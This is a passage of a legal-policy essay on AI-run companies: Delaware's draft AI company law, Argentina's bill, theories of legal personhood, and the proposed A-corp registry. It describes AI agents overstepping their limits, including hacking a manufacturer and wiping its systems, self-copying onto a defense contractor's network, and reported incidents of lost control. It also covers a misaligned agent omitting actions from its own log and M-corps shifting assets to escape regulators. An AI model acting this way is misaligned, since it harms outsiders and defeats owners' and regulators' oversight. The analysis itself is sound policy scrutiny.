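The AIC's member keeps a lot of power, although The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes the AIC as an entity with no human in charge. No human is in charge of the daily business, but the member can change the agent's abilities or training, read any company record, and dissolve the company at any time. Only the member can sue to enforce the AIC's rights. If the AIC loses its manager, the member has to run the business until it designates another agent, which it must do within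 30 days.

The draft does not require the member to monitor the agent, and its definition of an AI agent is hard to reconcile with close supervision. The agent must pursue "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". Under a strict reading, software whose every decision a human approves is not an AI agent, and a court can dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days. The drafters probably meant to describe the software's capabilities, and a judge is unlikely to punish a member for being careful. Still, the drafters could easily add a sentence saying that a member may supervise the agent as closely as it wants.

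The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record, and an electronic mark counts as a signature. An ordinary LLC has no such duty. A complete log would help anyone trying to reconstruct what went wrong, but the agent writes the log itself, and a misaligned agent might leave things out. The draft does not require a second log that the agent cannot edit. It also does not require anyone to read the log promptly, and misconduct can go unnoticed for a long time, as Anthropic's false murder tip shows.

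The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. The duty of care could amount to a duty to supervise, but only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so a careless member would have to sue itself. A court-appointed receiver might be able to bring the claim while winding up the company, but the draft does not clearly allow this. The operating agreement could probably excuse ordinary carelessness anyway, because the draft only stops it from excusing bad faith, deliberate misconduct and willful violations of law.

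Claims such as fraud require proof that the defendant knew or intended something, and a company could argue that software does neither. Section 81-103 of the draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Ayres and Balkin proposed a similar presumption of intent.

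The presumption of knowledge is very broad when the agent runs on a modern AI model. If the agent sells a defective used machine and the model's training data included a recall notice for it, the AIC is presumed to know about the defect, even if the notice played no part in the agent's reasoning. The member is not presumed to know what the agent knows, so the presumption helps a victim win against the AIC but doesn't help them hold its owner liable.

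An AIC could not be Bayern's company with no members, because it dissolves as soon as it has no member. Many LLC laws allow a 90-day grace period, but an AIC gets none, and its operating agreement cannot change this. One AIC cannot be the member of another, which rules out the simplest way for two of them to own each other. A founder might get around this by having each AIC own an ordinary LLC that owns the other AIC. The bill does not forbid this, but a state committee has to approve every AIC and could refuse. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, to dissolve an AIC that breaks the law or strays from its stated purpose. Under the model LLC statute, such a request has to come from a member.

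### The member's shield

In exchange for its protection, the member has to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". This means that the AIC

- can continue as a going concern,
- has sufficient capital for the businesses it is engaged in,
- can pay its debts as they fall due,
- has assets worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount, counting liabilities that are still contingent, and
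- holds at least the minimum capital amount in cash or something close to cash.

The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set.

Section 81-303 states the ordinary rule of limited liability, then extends it. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when the agent acted, a court cannot hold the member liable under agency law, or solely because the AIC was the member's "instrumentality", a term courts use when they pierce the veil of a company that its owner treated as a mere tool.

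This could help oversight. In ordinary company law, an owner who gets involved in daily decisions gives plaintiffs evidence that the company was only the owner's tool or agent, so owners have a reason to keep away. The member of an AIC could read the logs and correct the agent with much less of this worry, just as limited liability would let a DAO's token holders vote more safely. But a member who never looked at the logs would get the same protection.

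The shield has two exceptions. The member is liable if it used the AIC to commit fraud or a willful violation of law, and the draft counts violations the member should have known about as willful. Misaligned conduct will rarely fit this exception, because a member whose agent does something unwanted has not used the company to do it.

The member is also liable if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's statement of purpose. This gives members a reason to monitor what the AIC does. If an AIC formed to resell industrial parts spends a month speculating in cryptocurrency, and the log shows all the trades, the member will struggle to explain why it did not know. The member's liability is less clear if the agent hacks a manufacturer to get better prices on parts, because a court might decide that the AIC was still in the parts business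 but conducting it illegally.

Apart from these exceptions, section 81-302 leaves the member liable under other law for its own conduct. A victim could still sue the member for negligently giving the agent too much access or ignoring earlier warnings.

Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, who writes about company law on the Business Law Prof Blog, has questioned whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. Jenkins questions the goal itself, asking why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The draft's text supports a doubt like Lipton's, because it leaves negligence claims open and its rules on capital may remove the member's protection in the cases where the member needs it.

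### $10 million of harm and $500,000 in the bank

Suppose an AIC that resells industrial parts has $500,000 in cash and no debts, and the minimum capital is $100,000. While looking for a price list, its agent breaks into a manufacturer's network and wipes the system that runs the factory, causing $10 million of harm. The member did not know about the break-in and was not negligent.

| | Just before | Just after |
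| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Liabilities | $0 | $10,000,000 |
| Minimum capital | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Surplus or shortfall | $400,000 surplus | $9,600,000 shortfall |

The manufacturer could first argue that $500,000 was never "sufficient capital" for this business. The result might depend on whether the judge compares the AIC with other parts dealers, most of which could not pay $10 million either, or considers what an agent with internet access can do. If the AIC had enough capital, the member qualifies for the extra protection in section 81-303(c), which depends only on capital at the time of the act.

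However, section 81-402(b) requires the member to make "additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Section 81-403 makes the member liable to the AIC for those contributions and lets the AIC's creditors enforce the obligation. The AIC is $9.6 million short, and the manufacturer is now one of its creditors.

The member's lawyer would say that the member owes nothing more. Section 81-303(a) makes the AIC's debts solely its own and protects the member from liability for them "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". A member needs that protection only when the AIC owes more than it has, so a duty to make up the difference would remove almost all of it. The draft also lets a court dissolve an AIC that is not adequately capitalized, which suggests that a member may let a failed company dissolve. On this reading, the member must add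 capital to cover losses only while the business continues. The manufacturer would collect at most $500,000, and the member would lose its stake.

The manufacturer's lawyer would reply that the contribution is the member's own debt to the AIC, and section 81-303(a) protects the member only from the AIC's debts. The lawyer would add that section 81-303(c) blocks arguments based on instrumentality and agency law, and the manufacturer's argument relies on neither. The definition of adequate capital counts liabilities, including contingent ones, so the shortfall could arise even before the manufacturer wins its lawsuit. On this reading, the member owes just over $9.6 million, and the manufacturer can make the member pay.

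Both are interpretations of a draft that no court has considered and that its drafters may still rewrite. The wording seems to favor the manufacturer, while the purpose favors the member. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that people would form an AIC for the same reason as any LLC, so that its owners are not automatically liable for its debts. The sponsors' summary does not settle the matter. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member is shielded "except where it fails to capitalize the company", which could refer to capital provided before the harm or after it.

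Another provision suggests that the drafters had not worked through a case like this. An AIC must reimburse its member for amounts incurred in lawsuits as the member, unless the claim arises from a breach of the member's duties of loyalty and care or of the limits on distributions. These exceptions do not include the duty to add capital, so, taken literally, the provision would require the AIC to refund the $9.6 million that a creditor had just forced the member to put in. A court would presumably reject that reading.

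The member stands to lose $500,000 under the member's reading and about $10 million under the manufacturer's. If the manufacturer is right, an AIC would protect its owner less than an ordinary LLC does, and few people would want one. Under the member's reading, the AIC is roughly an LLC with a compulsory deposit and a log.

Even if the manufacturer wins on this point, it might not get paid. Applicants to Delaware's test program have to be companies or similar entities, not individuals, and the applicant becomes the AIC's member. The humans behind the AIC would own the company that owns it, which would give them a second layer of limited liability. An applicant has to prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft does not expressly require it to stay that way. If the applicant's only valuable asset is the AIC, a $9.6 million claim against the applicant is worth very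 little.

### A test with an end date

Under the draft, anyone forming an AIC would need approval through a regulatory sandbox, a program in which the state relaxes some rules so that companies can test something new under supervision. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's supreme court, would normally decide on each application within 30 days. It could exempt an applicant from particular Delaware rules if the agency responsible for each rule agreed. Neither Callahan nor another committee member, Allan Kyle, could tell Spotlight Delaware which rules applicants might want to avoid, so the liability shield is probably the main reason to apply.

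The draft's strongest oversight requirements apply at this stage. An applicant has to

- describe the risks to the public,
- explain how it would promptly stop unauthorized activity by the agent if the state suspended the test,
- swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent, and
- promise to report adverse events promptly and open its records to audit.

The committee must also decide whether the applicant has a sufficient plan to monitor the agent. Once the test is running, the Secretary of State can suspend it immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the member is breaking the law or harming Delaware's residents.

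All this goes well beyond ordinary LLC law. But the ability to stop an agent helps only if somebody notices that it needs stopping, and applicants may overestimate their ability to stop one. California alleges in its complaint that even OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents. Most applicants would have far fewer safety staff than OpenAI.

An AIC in the sandbox may test its business only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as entities, not individuals. It could sell to a restaurant but not to the restaurant's customers. Before dealing with a counterparty, it must disclose who its member is, that the shield applies, that Delaware does not endorse the test, when the test will end, and where to complain. A business that knows this can demand a deposit or a guarantee, or deal with someone else. The manufacturer in the example had no chance to take these precautions because it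 was not doing business with the AIC.

Much of what the state learns about an agent's behavior would stay secret. Records that a member gives the committee would be exempt from Delaware's public records law, and Quinn identifies this exemption as the proposal's big transparency question. State and federal agencies could see the records, but a business deciding whether to trust an AIC could not look up whether the AIC's agent had caused trouble before. The committee would not have to publish its final report until after the last test ends.

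Each test can last up to 24 months. The sandbox closes 30 months after it starts, and the act expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. When an AIC dissolves and publishes a notice, people with claims it did not know about have three years to sue. But the member has to keep its records for only two years after leaving the sandbox, so it could lawfully destroy the agent's log while a victim still had time to file. The act might also have expired by then, and the draft does not specify what would happen to the claims or the member's liability shield.

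The Secretary of State would have an unusual number of roles: administering the sandbox, chairing the committee, appointing two of its voting members, setting the minimum capital and registering the companies whose fees the state hopes to collect. Secretary Patibanda-Sanchez is also one of the proposal's main promoters, together with the head of the company leading its development. Rejected applicants could not appeal to a court, and people harmed by an AIC that the committee should have rejected would have no way to challenge its approval.

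Legislators still have time to change the Delaware bill. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027, and because it imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. On October 26, James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Meyer for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

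### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's bill, from May 2026, is much more ambitious. Delaware's AIC would be a supervised exception to ordinary company law, whereas Argentina would include AI-run companies in the general law from the start. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the bill would replace the company law in force since 1972 and add automated companies and DAOs to the forms a business can take. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, designed it. According to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026), it would also move more company procedures online and reduce the state's role in how companies organize themselves.

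Shareholders bear nearly all responsibility under the Delaware draft, but the Argentine bill makes them optional. It instead provides for a human representative, a compliance officer and unlimited liability for the promoter, who sets up the entity.

| | Delaware draft | Argentine bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Exactly one member; the company dissolves without one | Shareholders optional |
| Named humans | A representative of the member | A human representative and a compliance officer |
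| Who might pay more than the company has | The member, if it must add capital, if an exception to the shield applies, or if it was itself at fault | The promoter |
| Place in the law | Temporary test that a state committee supervises | Part of a new general company law |

Unlimited liability for the promoter could be a stronger safeguard than anything in the Delaware draft. If it covers everything the company does throughout its existence, a promoter with a house and savings has a strong reason to keep watching the agent, even without owning a share. In the case of the wiped factory system, the promoter would owe the $9.5 million that the company could not pay. If the liability covers only setting the company up, the promoter would have good reason to be careful at the start but little reason afterwards. Either way, the manufacturer could collect no more than the promoter owned, so founders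 would have an incentive to find a promoter with no money.

A human representative who accepts legal papers makes the company easier to sue, but only someone with access to the agent and the authority to stop it can prevent harm. A compliance officer needs the same authority, and if the company has no shareholders, there is no owner to notice when the officer stops doing the job. In Delaware, by contrast, the member can change or shut down the agent, whether or not it has an incentive to do so.

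Sturzenegger defended the bill in the Senate on June 24. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, quotes him as saying that there is no reason to think these companies would be less safe. That claim was already hard to defend after the PocketOS deletion in April, and the Hugging Face attack in July made it harder. The agents in those incidents were not running companies, but an agent that runs a company can make similar mistakes with its bank account. Muñoz reports objections about liability, the state's ability to supervise the new entities, money laundering and jobs.

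The bill then stalled. Committee debate resumed on August 11 despite the criticism, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Senado*. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee around August 19, when specialists gave senators conflicting advice.

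## Is a company run by AI a legal person in the ordinary sense?

An LLC run by an AI agent is a legal person in the same sense as any other LLC, and the office that registers it does not check who or what will make its decisions. The agent itself is not a legal person, only something the company uses. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) surveyed the law in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* and found that AI counts as an object everywhere the law addresses its status.

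Critics of these companies mostly accept this and argue that the law should change. They think corporate personhood works only because a company has humans behind it whom courts can command or jail and the public can shame. Whether they are right depends partly on what a legal person is, which lawyers have long disagreed about.

### Three accounts of the legal person

The oldest account treats a company as a fiction that the state grants. According to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), this account is traditionally credited to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in about 1250 that a monastery could hold rights as a *persona ficta*. A monastery has no soul, so its rights differed in kind from a human's. Innocent also held that the Church could not excommunicate a corporate body, so the difficulty of punishing one dates from about the same time.

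"Fiction" here means something people made, not something imaginary. Alexander and colleagues compare companies to money, which exists although it depends on convention. In their terms, the law constitutes a company, whereas it only recognizes a human being, so a legislature can create a company with no humans in it. States have created unusual companies before. In 1930 several states set up the Bank for International Settlements by treaty as both a company with shares and an international body, though some of them doubted that this was legally possible. A tribunal later held that the bank was an international legal person because the states' agreements made it one. On this account, the only question about an AI-run company is whether it would be useful.

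A second account, from legal philosopher Visa Kurki's 2019 book, treats personhood as a bundle of separable parts. Some are passive, such as owning property and being protected against violence. Others are active, such as making contracts and answering for one's own crimes. A baby has most of the passive parts and almost none of the active ones. The parts can also be separated in more unusual ways. Roman slaves, for example, were not legal persons but ran businesses with a fund called the *peculium*. Humans and corporations, the two classic categories in Kurki's later book, *Legal Personhood* (2023), have different bundles.

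An American corporation can own land, sue and spend money on political speech, but it cannot vote. Since 1906 the Supreme Court has also refused to let corporations withhold documents because they are self-incriminating. If an AI agent causes harm, someone who runs it in their own name can sometimes plead the Fifth Amendment to avoid handing over records, but an LLC cannot, so investigators can demand its agent's logs.

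Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, apply the bundle account to AI in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They propose that societies assign parts of the bundle separately to solve particular problems. An AI could face sanctions without having a vote, for example. A legislature could let an AI-run company own property, forbid it to fund political campaigns, and make its owner pay whatever the company cannot. Calling the company a legal person does not determine any of these rules.

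On the third account, legal personhood depends on moral standing. Humans are persons because of what they are, and a government that refuses to recognize them is making a mistake. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, apply this standard to AI and argue that an AI could deserve the kind of personhood humans have only if it had a unified conscious experience that lasted over time and included real pleasure and pain. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious. Even if these networks were conscious, Hoel and Aguirre argue, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because leading AI systems increasingly operate as swarms.

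Whether an AI is conscious matters a great deal for AI rights but very little for AI-run companies. An LLC that resells industrial parts is a legal person even though nobody thinks it can suffer. If its AI manager turned out to be conscious, the company would still be a separate person from the manager, just as it is when the manager is human. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) warns that it is easy to forget the distinction between people and legal persons, and gives the free speech rights of American corporations as an example of the damage this causes.

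### Does a company need humans behind it?

In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published an influential case against legal personhood for AI. They accept that personhood is a fiction and that its parts are separable, so they see no conceptual obstacle to making a robot a legal person. But they object that a legal duty is worth little if nobody can enforce it.

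Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expect two kinds of abuse. Humans would use artificial persons as liability shields, and machines would violate people's rights without anyone being accountable. Courts can sometimes pierce the veil to reach the people behind a legal person, but a robot might have had no human directing it since its creation. Legislators could require its creators to put money in an account, but the money might run out. When a human cannot pay, the law has other tools, and victims may at least get an apology. The three think these are useless against a machine, which could become a "legal black hole" that absorbs its creators' responsibility.

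Their main historical example is the International Tin Council, an organization that a group of states used to try to corner the world tin market. It borrowed heavily and could not pay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. In 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that the creditors could not collect from the member states, because they had dealt with the Council, not its members.

But humans ran the Tin Council, and its members included several governments. The creditors lost because the members were not liable for its debts. The case is therefore good evidence about what happens when the law shields an organization's members, but weak evidence that it matters whether a human or a machine is in charge.

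A better argument for the importance of humans inside a company is that they answer for their own acts. An employee who breaks into a manufacturer's network is personally liable for the damage and may go to prison, even if the employer is a company with limited liability. When an AI agent does the same thing, there is no employee to sue or prosecute, yet the company's owner still has the usual protection of limited liability.

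Hoel and Aguirre emphasize that companies run by AI, which they call "machine corporations" or M-corps, don't face the threat of prison. According to Markovic's (2026) summary of their argument in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, the worst an M-corp can face is a fine or dissolution, so it can break a rule whenever it expects the profit to exceed the fine. A competitor run by humans makes the same calculation but also has to consider that somebody might go to prison. Blycha and colleagues also observe that nobody can put an AI system in jail, and that a company's legal responsibility ultimately leads back to identifiable humans.

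*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) argues that the best analogy for robot rights is corporate rights, which could shield AI from legal accountability. In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV opposed legal personhood for AI because it could limit human accountability, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Pope Leo Comes Out Swinging Against AI Personhood*.

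Prison is probably less important than Hoel and Aguirre suggest once a company has already done wrong, since prosecutors often settle with companies without charging any individual. It matters more beforehand. A bookkeeper whose boss asks for false accounts may refuse or tell someone, partly out of fear. An AI agent may also refuse, but if it does, the reason is probably how its developer trained it. (Whether the threat of losing money could restrain the agent is a separate problem.)

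A court's power to command a company also depends on humans. If a judge orders an ordinary company to stop dumping chemicals, directors who ignore the order risk punishment for contempt of court. Delaware's AIC would have someone in a similar position, because its member can change the agent or shut the company down. Bayern's LLC with no members would have no such person, so the judge would have to order outsiders to act, for instance by telling a bank to freeze the account or a hosting company to switch off the server.

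That could work well against an agent that depends on one American bank and one American host, but it would work badly in the scenario Hoel and Aguirre describe, where thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files court challenges, moves the assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. LoPucki had the same worry about software that copies itself into new companies.

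Shame depends on who the owner is. Andon Labs has a reputation to lose, but if an AIC's only member were an obscure holding company, few people would know whom to blame.

The critics are right that a company with no human behind it is harder to control, but their requirement that there be one is too easy to satisfy. An LLC whose only member never looks at what the agent does would meet it, and so would a company that paid a stranger to be its official representative. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable human who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. According to Markovic, they admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human.

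### Would the AI inherit the company's rights?

Hoel and Aguirre's second objection concerns political power. American companies have acquired many of the rights humans have. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) argues that an AI running a company would inherit all of these rights, including the right to spend money on elections. He expects AIs to use whatever rights they get to campaign for more, and thinks they would do this better than companies because people sympathize more easily with AIs.

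"Inherit" is too strong as a legal description, because a human chief executive does not acquire a company's rights by running it. The company keeps those rights, and its owners can dismiss an executive who uses them badly. But if the owner of an AI-run company never intervenes, the agent can use the company's rights almost as if they were its own, so Hoel's worry is reasonable in practice.

The legal position is less clear if a company has no owners. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that the law extends rights to corporations to protect the people associated with them. On that reasoning, a company with no people would have a weak claim to free speech, though it would still need to own property and make contracts to serve any purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* similarly distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies and rivers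 from the "thick" personhood of citizens, which includes political rights. American corporations already have more than thin personhood because they have free speech rights, so a legislature that wanted AI-run companies to have only thin personhood would have to restrict their rights expressly. Any human owners might then argue that the restriction violated their own rights.

### The case for limited personhood

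Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, considered many of these problems in 1992. He imagined an AI that helps a human trustee invest a trust's money. The AI gradually takes over more of the work, until the human does little except sign documents. Then someone creating a new trust names the AI as trustee to avoid paying a human's fee.

Solum considered the objection that an AI trustee cannot take responsibility because it could not compensate the beneficiaries if it mismanaged their money. He replied that it could have insurance. He also considered the objection that a trustee needs judgment, since circumstances change in ways the trust's creator did not foresee. He thought this might limit an AI to simple trusts that leave few hard choices. He did not think either objection showed that an AI could never be a legal person. He treated personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that varies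 with the kind of entity, so an AI trustee would not need the rights of a human being.

His reply about insurance is reasonable but incomplete. An insurer would have its own reason to watch the agent. But a bad trustee mainly hurts the trust's beneficiaries, and the trust's creator knowingly chose an AI. An agent that wipes a stranger's factory system hurts someone who had no say in using it, and the damage may far exceed what any insurer agreed to cover.

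*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most ambitious functional argument. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems with human-level abilities to be misaligned by default, and fear that each side would then have reason to disempower the other first. They propose giving such systems the basic economic rights that companies already have: to own property, make contracts and sue. AIs that could trade with humans over many years would have something to lose from a conflict. They base the case on human safety and do not rely on the welfare of AIs.

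This argument supports the Delaware bill less than it might appear to. An AIC's property belongs to the company, and the member can dissolve the company at any time. The agent gains nothing of its own, so it has no new reason to avoid conflict with humans. A company with no members would come closer to what Salib and Goldstein want, but it would be the hardest kind for humans to oversee. If they are right, long-run safety from very capable AI may require giving up some of the control that makes today's wrappers tolerable.

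A more modest defense is that a state can dissolve a corporation it created. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that switching off an AI would raise a difficult conflict of rights only if the AI were a natural person, as humans are. A corporate person has no such claim to go on existing, so in their view the state's power to dissolve AI-run corporations already provides an off-switch.

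The state's power to dissolve a company is a good answer to the fear that registering an AI's company would give the AI a right to live, but it does much less to stop a misaligned agent. Dissolution ends the company's ability to own property and make contracts, but the software may keep running on a server that someone else owns. The state has some discretion, but it must follow a legal process, which takes time. Delaware also cannot dissolve a company created under Marshall Islands law.

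### Europe's electronic persons

The European Union came closest to considering personhood for the machines themselves. In a nonbinding resolution on robotics adopted on February 16, 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider a range of options. One was to create a legal status, in the long run, that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

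Press coverage focused on the idea of robots as persons, but the same paragraph of the resolution contained a proposal closer to a liability wrapper. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users could receive limited liability if they paid into a compensation fund. Delaware's draft offers a similar exchange, except that the money is held in the company's account instead of a shared fund.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against electronic personality. They said the proposal overestimated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of personhood fitted robots. A robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, which they thought absurd, and it could not have the status of a company because a company has humans behind it to represent and direct it. Hoel and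 Aguirre make the same argument about M-corps, but the letter's version is more persuasive because a robot that is itself a legal person need not have an owner, whereas most AI-run companies do.

*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, groups the claim for electronic personhood with similar claims for corporations, fetuses, animals and trees. Supporters tend to present each new kind of person as the next step in a progressive expansion of rights. That framing distracted from the more practical question of who would pay for damage caused by AI.

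The Commission never proposed electronic personality. An expert group it appointed concluded in 2019 that electronic personality was unnecessary, because the law could attribute harm by autonomous systems to existing persons. In October 2020 the Parliament reversed itself and asked for liability rules based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since put the duties on the companies that make and use AI, including through the new Product Liability Directive.

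### Do state bans stop an AI from running an LLC?

In the United States, several states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four. These are three of the laws:

| State | Year | What the law does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | 2022 | Provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Excludes AI from the legal definition of a person |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant AI legal personhood or recognize it |

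The laws also cover animals or parts of the natural environment, and company law was not their sponsors' main concern. North Dakota's sponsor said he wanted to keep the rights of personhood exclusive to human beings, and the state senate agreed 47 to 0. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, finds that legislators used genetics to decide what counts as a person. Corporations would not be persons by that standard either, but the legislators did not intend to abolish them.

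None of these laws would stop an AI from running an ordinary LLC, because the state grants the software nothing. They might not cover Bayern's construction for the same reason. Markovic reports the same conclusion from Hoel and Aguirre's study. A court would have to read Utah's statute very broadly to accept the argument that the state recognizes an AI's personhood in substance when it registers a company that the AI controls.

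The bans might affect who can formally manage an LLC. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah all base their LLC laws on RULLCA, the model statute that Bayern relied on, and RULLCA defines a manager as a "person". An AI agent therefore cannot hold that title in those states, and probably could not have held it before the bans. This hardly matters, because the human member can keep the title and let the agent make the decisions, or use an operating agreement like Bayern's.

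A ban in Utah also might not keep out a Delaware AIC. Under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law would govern how the AIC is managed. Utah would be recognizing the Delaware company without recognizing its AI manager. Utah could, however, pass a separate law refusing such companies permission to do business there.

Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would deny AI personhood and bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of any company. That would rule out the AIC's basic structure for Ohio companies. The ban would be much harder to enforce where a human manager simply approves everything an agent recommends.

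## Does a registered company make it easier to find who is answerable?

Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have a human who is responsible for what it does. Some supporters of AI-run companies want that too, and think a new kind of company is the best way to get it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the strongest case. It argues that before a court can decide who should pay for what an AI agent did, someone has to work out which agent did it and for whom.

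### Which AI did it?

Their main example takes place in 2030. A user accepts Claude's offer to speed up the home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and brings in some small open-source agents to test the router and nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been piggybacking on a defense contractor's. By then the open-source agents no longer exist. A Claude agent that approved part of the setup appears in the logs, but nobody admits to running it.

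Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and the human behind it "thin identity", and compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers' identities. They also want "thick identity", which would tell AI agents apart so that the law could penalize the agents themselves. Even innocent users have a reason to prefer that their agents can't be traced to them, in case something goes wrong. Hiding is also easy, because starting another copy of a model takes far less effort than stealing someone's identity or setting up a shell company.

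In July, Hugging Face detected and contained an attack but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the company responsible, according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations, and the connection became clear only when the two investigations came together.

### How an A-corp would work

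Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI agents would run. It would be a legal person like any other company, but its founders would have to disclose who owns it. Delaware and Wyoming do not require this of an ordinary LLC. The LLC's founding document must name a registered agent, who accepts legal papers for the company, but need not name the owners. A change in an A-corp's ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

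Each A-corp would also have a secure digital certificate. The owner would give an AI manager a private key, which the manager would use to sign whatever it does in the company's name. A bank or supplier would check the signature against a national registry in milliseconds, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. The manager could issue narrower permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to view network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. If the registry published these limits, any purchase above an agent's limit would fail.

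An act would count as the company's if, and only if, it had a valid certificate. The company could not escape liability for a certified act by arguing that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority. This would be stricter than the law on employees, which has an exception for private errands.

The certificate is more useful for tracing an agent's purchases than its break-ins. An agent must identify itself to buy from a supplier that checks, but it can guess a router's password without showing a certificate. In Arbel and colleagues' account of the home network case, investigators find the permission that authorized a purchase and trace it to the A-corp's main key. If the agent broke in without buying anything, there might be no signature to trace, and the A-corp could argue that the unsigned intrusion was not its act. Legislators could make an A-corp liable for everything its agents do,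 signed or not, but investigators would still need another way to connect the intrusion to the A-corp.

It is also unclear how easily a victim could learn the owner's name. Arbel and colleagues want ownership on the public record, but they also compare the certificate to a credit card, where the shop sees that the card is valid but only the bank knows whose it is unless a court orders disclosure. If the certificate worked that way, a victim would need a lawyer or the police to find out who the owner is.

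### Why cap what the owners can lose?

Arbel and colleagues would give the owners of A-corps ordinary limited liability. They think this would leave enough human accountability, since owners could lose their stake and courts could pierce the veil of an A-corp that had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud. People who ordered the wrongdoing or negligently built the AI would remain liable for doing so. In the remaining cases, where no human could practicably have prevented the harm, Arbel and colleagues argue that making the owner pay would deter nobody and might be unfair.

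This argument understates the importance of the owner's earlier choices. An owner who could not have caught a particular mistake could still have given the agent less access, or not used an agent for that job. The prospect of paying for the damage would affect those decisions too.

Their second reason is that limited liability would encourage people to register, because someone who runs an agent through an A-corp would risk less than someone who runs it anonymously and gets caught. They say they are "not dogmatists" about this. If experience showed that owners should pay more, they would let courts pierce the corporate veil more often, strengthen vicarious liability, or even give owners unlimited liability.

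However, they do not expect enough people to register voluntarily, even with this incentive. Businesses that deal with agents will often want to see a certificate, but this leaves four gaps:

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check anything.
- An agent can lie about which company it belongs to.
- Some customers, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity.
- Other businesses would rather not look closely, because checking costs money and what they don't know can't be held against them.

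They therefore think the law should eventually require agents to act through A-corps when doing anything significant in public, and require businesses to check that agents are doing so. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A milder version would cover only riskier fields such as finance, healthcare and driving.

If registration becomes compulsory, there is much less need to reward people for it. The incentive argument therefore supports limited liability mainly during the transition to compulsory registration, and legislators could write an end date into the law. Without one, owners used to the protection would probably fight to keep it.

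An A-corp's certificate would reveal that an AI was acting, which an ordinary company's name does not, but some harmful agents would never register, whatever the law required. LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, because that is where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by humans. Arbel and colleagues hope to put pressure on unregistered agents by shutting them out of banks, American markets and rented computing power. That would hamper an agent that has to buy things but do little about one that runs a downloaded model on its owner's machines.

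A registry could still be worthwhile even if only law-abiding owners registered. Ordinary companies ran the agents behind the PocketOS deletion, the false murder tip and the attack on Hugging Face, and they would probably have complied with a registration rule.

### Putting a human-controlled company on top

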